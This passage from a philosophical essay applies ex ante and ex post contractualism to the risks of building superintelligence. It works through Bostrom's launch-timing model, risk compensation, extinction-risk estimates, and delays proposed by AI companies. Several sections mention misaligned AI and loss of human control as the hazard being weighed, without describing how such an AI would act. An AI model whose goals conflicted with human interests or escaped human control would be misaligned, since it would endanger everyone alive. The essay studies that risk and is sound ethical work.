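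That version of the principle covers only people who are certain to exist. Mogensen argues that someone who exists in only some outcomes has no level of welfare in the others, and so has no prospect for us to evaluate. We could accept this limit, as he thinks a contractualist reasonably might, but then respect for people's attitudes to risk would give us almost no guidance about the distant future.

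### The same problems on the ex post view

Ex post contractualists who discount complaints by probability also have to decide whose odds to use. Ann and Ben will live or die together, so the worst-off person's risk is the same as Ben's, and changing the estimate changes the ex post complaint as much as the ex ante one. Mongin made a similar criticism of economists who apply the Pareto principle only to outcomes, because they tell a planner to use her own probabilities but don't explain how to arrive at them. Spurious unanimity is less of a threat to ex post contractualists, because they don't claim that a policy is justified if everyone would accept the odds.

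When many people face independent risks, disagreement about the odds often doesn't change the ex post verdict. If a million children get the risky vaccine, at least one will almost certainly die whether it fails in one child in 1,000 or one in 100,000, so the strongest complaint is about 8 either way. The ex ante view is more sensitive to the estimate near the point where the gamble stops being worthwhile, since it permits the vaccine at a failure rate of 19 per cent and forbids it at 21.

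Attitudes to risk raise a different difficulty, because "the child who does worst" is a different child in different outcomes, so the government has no one person whose caution it could respect. An ex post contractualist could still give unlikely harms more weight than their probabilities. But the two cautious weights in the table would make a tiny risk of death count only about 2 or 2.6 times as much as before, so the complaint against the gas in California would still be trivial. And if someone is almost certain to die, the complaint already has nearly its full weight.

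When everyone faces the same substantial risk, how cautious people are can determine whether a policy is acceptable on both views. Suppose a policy would raise everyone's welfare from 9 to 10 but has a 5 per cent chance of killing them all. A risk-neutral person values it at 9.5 and would accept it. Someone who squares the probability of survival values it at about 9.03 and would only just accept it. Someone close to the limit of reasonable caution values it at about 8.76 and would refuse it.

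## Applying the two tests to the development of advanced AI

Anyone who builds a sufficiently dangerous AI system puts the whole world at risk, including people who have never heard of AI. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) gives the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan. If someone creates superintelligence, meaning AI with far greater general intelligence than any human, she bears her share of the risk that it will destroy humanity. The paper argues that fairness therefore requires that she get a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well.

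Bostrom and colleagues generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risks that others' activities impose on them, especially if nobody could fully compensate them for the harm itself. Nobody could compensate the victims of an extinction, but promising the girl a share of the benefits still improves her prospects beforehand, even though she will collect it only if she survives. They add that the principle could stifle useful innovation if innovators had to pay for the risks they create but were not rewarded for the good they do to others.

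Sharing the gains might also cost relatively little. By one calculation, if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5 per cent of its output would be enough to give everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. Because nobody knows who will profit most from superintelligence, most people have reason to agree in advance to share the gains, as a kind of insurance.

Bostrom and colleagues address their proposal to anyone who cares about fairness, whatever moral theory they hold, and don't say how large a commensurate share would be. An ex ante contractualist can set a minimum, because development is in the girl's interest only if her share at least makes up for the risk she runs.

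### Surgery or Russian roulette

Some critics of AI companies compare developing superintelligence to Russian roulette. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) thinks it is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die eventually. He believes superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so never building it is also dangerous.

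In his simplest model, we must either launch superintelligence now or never launch it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If it succeeds, everyone's annual risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country and stays there, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. When the risk of failure is *x*, launching raises average life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so *x* must be below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

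The 97 per cent figure depends heavily on valuing distant years as much as near ones. Bostrom also considers people who care less about the distant future. If we apply his discount rate of 3 per cent a year to the same choice, the limit falls to about 44 per cent.

In Bostrom's analysis, a risk of 97 per cent is the point at which launching now stops being better than never launching. He does not recommend launching at that risk, and most of the paper is about when to launch. He considers only the interests of people already alive, leaves future generations for later work, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

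In his models of delay, safety research reduces the risk while people go on dying of other causes. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and researchers cut the remaining risk by a tenth each year. By his formula, the best delay before launch is about nine years, when the risk has fallen to 19 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best delay is about eight months. Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is very high and safety research progresses neither very quickly nor very slowly.

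In a more detailed model, researchers learn fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because they can then test the system itself. Bostrom therefore tends to favour moving quickly until that point and then pausing for some months or a few years. He warns that a badly run pause could drive the work underground or into military programmes, or become a permanent ban.

Bostrom also accepts that people's interests differ. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Giving priority to the worse off would therefore usually bring the best date forward. It might instead delay it if a life were more or less complete at seventy, because the young would then have the most to lose, but he rejects that idea for a world where old people could regain their health.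 He does not address whether some countries or companies would gain more than others.

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's paper reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls its restriction to living people a kind of "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the conclusions readers will draw. He also objects that Bostrom mostly counts people's well-being and ignores their preferences. He expects that most people, if asked whether they would accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand years of life, would think the question mad. He criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent, and thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

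Contractualists can accept only part of this. Like Bostrom, they have trouble finding a complaint for people who will never exist, although living people can object on their own behalf to losing their children or the projects they hoped others would continue. They also don't treat a majority vote as decisive, since a minority may have a strong complaint against a policy that most people want. But Häggström is right that the surgery analogy is incomplete, because a surgeon normally asks the patient and treats one person with one disease, while superintelligence would affect eight billion people at once, many of them healthy.

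### Each person's figure

The ex ante Pareto principle requires a gain for every person, so an average gain isn't enough. Bostrom works mainly with averages and doesn't discuss contractualism, so the individual figures below extend his model, and the contractualist verdicts are inferences from those figures. Suppose success adds 20 years to a person's life and failure kills everyone immediately.

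| Years left without superintelligence | Years left if it succeeds | Person gains if the risk is below | Expected years at a risk of 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 80 | 25% | 56 (loses 4) |
| 40 | 60 | 33% | 42 (gains 2) |
| 8 | 28 | 71% | 19.6 (gains 11.6) |
| 40, with no share in the benefits | 40 | never | 28 (loses 12) |

At a risk of 30 per cent, the average person gains two years in expectation, but someone with 60 years left loses four. At risks between 25 and 71 per cent, development improves the prospects of the person with 8 years left only by worsening those of the person with 60. In that range, the choice is competitive ex ante, and the ex ante Pareto principle doesn't apply.

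An ex ante contractualist can still compare their complaints. If we measure a complaint by the net change in someone's expected years, the older person has the stronger complaint up to a risk of about 37 per cent, and the younger person has the stronger complaint above that. So development might be permissible at a risk of 30 per cent, but we could not justify it to the younger person as a good bet for her.

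If everyone got 1,400 years, the disagreement would nearly disappear. The person with 60 years left would gain in expectation at any risk below 96 per cent, and the person with 8 years left at any risk below 99 per cent. The argument from everyone's prospects is therefore much stronger if Bostrom is right about how long people could live and everyone has access to the treatment.

Any added risk of death makes people who get no benefit worse off in expectation, even if average life expectancy rises. Suppose advanced AI would raise life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400 for half the world and leave it at 40 for the other half. If everyone also faced a 10 per cent risk of immediate death, average life expectancy would rise to 648 years, while the excluded half's would fall to 36.

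If the treatment is cheap to provide, ex ante contractualists must insist that everyone share in it, for much the same reason that they should insure a farmer against falling debris. Excluded people would lose an enormous amount by going without the treatment, and each of the others would lose very little by helping to pay for it. Excluding people might seem permissible if the only alternative considered is no development, because an excluded person then loses only four expected years and each of the others gains more than a thousand. But the excluded can also compare their prospects with those they would have if everyone shared. Promises to share are not enough, since a promise that a company will probably break adds little to anyone's prospects.

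### Current estimates and the share they call for

The size of the share depends on the risk, and prominent people disagree widely about how large the risk is. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Most of the other estimates here come from Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

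| Person | Estimate | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | more than 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | existential catastrophe or "doom" |
| Elon Musk | about 20% | "doom" |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% | a catastrophic outcome |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "doom" |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | no figure, but much less likely than a nuclear holocaust | "doom" |
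| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | no figure, but a "meaningful risk" | irreversible loss of control in the very near term |

Christiano's statement comes from Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Scribner points out that some of these people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, so they are not all estimating the same thing. Hinton himself says that anyone who gives such a number is guessing. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a figure like Hubinger's sounds scientific although no data support it. That is a good reason not to rely on any single estimate, but we can still ask what each would imply. How to choose one when people dispute the odds is a separate problem.

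At a risk of 10 per cent, someone with 60 years left needs 6.7 extra years from success to break even. Someone with 40 years left needs 4.4, and someone with 8 needs about 11 months. At 20 per cent, these figures rise to 15, 10 and 2 years. If success doesn't lengthen her life, the rest of it has to be 11 per cent better to make up for a 10 per cent risk, or 25 per cent better for a 20 per cent risk. These figures give a minimum for the commensurate share of the girl in Azerbaijan. An income of $40,000 a year might well be enough for her, but it would do much less for someone who already earns more. On Yampolskiy's estimate, no share could be enough, because a 0.01 per cent chance of 1,400 years is worth only about seven weeks.

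These figures assume that the decision adds all of the estimated risk. A company might reply that it adds much less, because its competitors will build superintelligence anyway. But every competitor could say the same, and together they would impose the full risk. Contractualists who test general principles should therefore ask what would happen if every company in that position were free to go ahead.

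### Extinction, a partial catastrophe and unequal gains

AI development could go badly without causing extinction. Bostrom mostly treats the risk as the chance that everybody dies, but he notes that it could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. The choice between these interpretations doesn't affect an average, or the ex ante view if the victims are random, but it matters on the ex post view.

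Suppose everyone has 40 years left and success adds 20. The table covers three possible outcomes separately, using the version of the ex post view that discounts each outcome's strongest complaint by that outcome's probability.

| Result of building superintelligence | Each person's expected years (40 without it) | Ex post complaint against building | Ex post complaint against never building |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
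| 10% chance that everyone dies | 54 | 4 | 18 |
| 60% chance that 1 in 100 people die, at random | 59.6 | 24 | 20 |
| Nobody dies, but half the people get no benefit | 50 if luck decides who, 40 for anyone sure to miss out | 0 | 20 |

On these figures, both views permit the risk of extinction, because everyone shares the same fate. They disagree about the risk of a partial catastrophe, such as a pandemic that someone engineers with AI's help. The ex ante view permits it, since each person's risk of death is only 0.6 per cent. The ex post view forbids it because there will probably be victims, even though its expected death toll is about a seventeenth of the extinction risk's. Other policies that carry both kinds of risk can also fail the ex post test because of the smaller disaster.

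Bostrom's larger figure for the benefit changes that verdict. If success brings 1,400 years, each victim of the pandemic still loses 40 years, but anyone who would have survived loses 1,360 if nobody builds superintelligence. If losses are measured in years, the ex post view would permit development even if a tenth of humanity were certain to die. This is because the treatment gives each survivor more than a victim loses, unlike the stadium or the treated water.

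Ex post contractualists could resist this conclusion by denying that the thousandth extra year is worth as much as the first, or by giving extra weight to complaints from people who are worse off. A child who dies at ten, for example, has a much shorter life than an adult who misses the treatment and dies at eighty. Both replies are plausible, but they require more than comparing what each person stands to lose.

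When gains are unequal but nobody dies, the ex ante result depends on why some people miss out. If luck decides who benefits, development improves everyone's prospects. If people in some countries are sure to get nothing, development does nothing for their prospects, and any added risk of extinction makes them worse. On the ex post view, people who miss out can't complain that someone built superintelligence, because they are no worse off than they would have been without it, but they can complain that nobody shared the treatment.

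Some survivors may end up worse off than if nobody had built advanced AI. Bostrom and colleagues warn that AI could replace most human labour and move income from workers to owners, and that in the extreme case one company or country could own everything. A worker who loses her livelihood and any political influence, and gets nothing in return, has a complaint on either view. If AI made it possible to keep people in permanent subjection, counting years of life would be badly misleading, because longer lives would make the outcome worse.

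### Claims to protection from misaligned AI

Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, discusses misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with human interests, while addressing a different question. Longtermists think we should give priority to the far future because so many people may live then. Moreno asks whether someone who refuses to add up different people's claims should agree. On the view she examines, we should help whoever has the strongest claim. A claim's strength depends on how much we could help that person, how badly off they are and how likely our help is to work.

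Moreno compares two groups of 1,000 people. The first is on a ship that may sink, and we can reduce the chance of its sinking by 1 in 1,000. The second has a deadly disease, and we can give each patient a medicine that reduces their chance of dying by the same amount, independently of the others. As with Gas and Guns, the two cases differ in the chance of saving anybody, which is only 1 in 1,000 on the ship but more than 60 per cent for the patients. She thinks this gives us a reason to help the patients, at least if the ex post view counts for something.

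Preventing a disaster with misaligned AI is more like saving the ship, because the disaster would affect all future generations together. If our efforts are very unlikely to make a difference, future people's claims are weak on both views. Moreno tentatively concludes that people who reject aggregation should concentrate on the near and medium term, except when we have a good enough chance of reducing an extinction risk.

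That exception may cover a government's decision about AI, although Moreno doesn't discuss that case. Unlike the philanthropist in Curran's example, a government deciding whether to allow a dangerous project might change the risk by several percentage points for everyone alive, as might an international agreement to slow such projects. Removing a 10 per cent risk of death gives someone with 60 years left an expected six more years of life, so she has a strong claim even though everyone else shares the risk.

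### Going more slowly

A policy can be better for everyone than never building superintelligence and still be worse for many people than building it more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei says he thinks the risk from AI development depends largely on how developers and governments behave, and he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He wants companies to slow down, but considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. He outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of progress.

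Anthropic has taken some small steps of its own. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It will also experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new leading model for research on making later models more capable. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that even an extra year or two before models become critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk.

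He doesn't say by how much, but we can use Bostrom's model to work out how much the delay must reduce the risk for a given person to gain from waiting. The table assumes that launching now carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction and that success gives everyone still alive 1,400 years of life. Each figure is the level to which the delay must reduce the risk.

| Length of delay | Person with 8 years left | Person with 60 years left |
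| --- | --- | --- |
| Six weeks | 8.7% | 9.8% |
| One year | not worth it even at zero risk | 8.5% |
| Two years | not worth it even at zero risk | 7.0% |

The older person loses by a year's delay because her chance of dying before the launch, about 12 per cent, is greater than the risk she would avoid. If success added only 20 years, she would gain from waiting a year, provided the risk fell below about 1.8 per cent. Bostrom's average also overstates the loss from waiting, because he assumes that 1 person in 40 dies each year. At 170,000 deaths a day, 62 million people die each year, which is less than 1 per cent of the world's population.

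A short delay that greatly reduces the risk could therefore be better for nearly everyone. A longer delay creates a conflict of interests ex ante, because younger people gain from it at the expense of those about to die. If we compare only the two people in the table, the ex ante view permits a year's delay if it reduces the risk from 10 per cent to below about 3.6 per cent. If the risk stays above that level, the older person has the stronger complaint.

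A year's delay is harder to justify on the ex post view. Someone will certainly die during that year, and there is a 90 per cent chance that this person would have had 1,400 years if nobody had waited, so their discounted complaint against waiting is 1,260 years. Even if a year's work would remove the risk completely, the complaint against launching immediately can't be more than 140 years, 10 per cent of 1,400. The ex post view, usually the more cautious of the two, therefore requires an immediate launch here.

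Few people would accept that conclusion, and it depends on treating a missed cure as equivalent to being killed. The person who dies while waiting dies of old age or disease, whereas a failed launch kills people who would otherwise have lived. A contractualist who thinks killing is worse than failing to save can therefore give less weight to the complaint of the person who dies waiting. But even a year's delay that removes the whole 10 per cent risk would be permissible only if she counted a year of life lost by waiting at no more than a ninth of a year lost in a failed launch. Otherwise, to justify the delay, she needs a separate principle that takes account of how many people each choice puts at risk.
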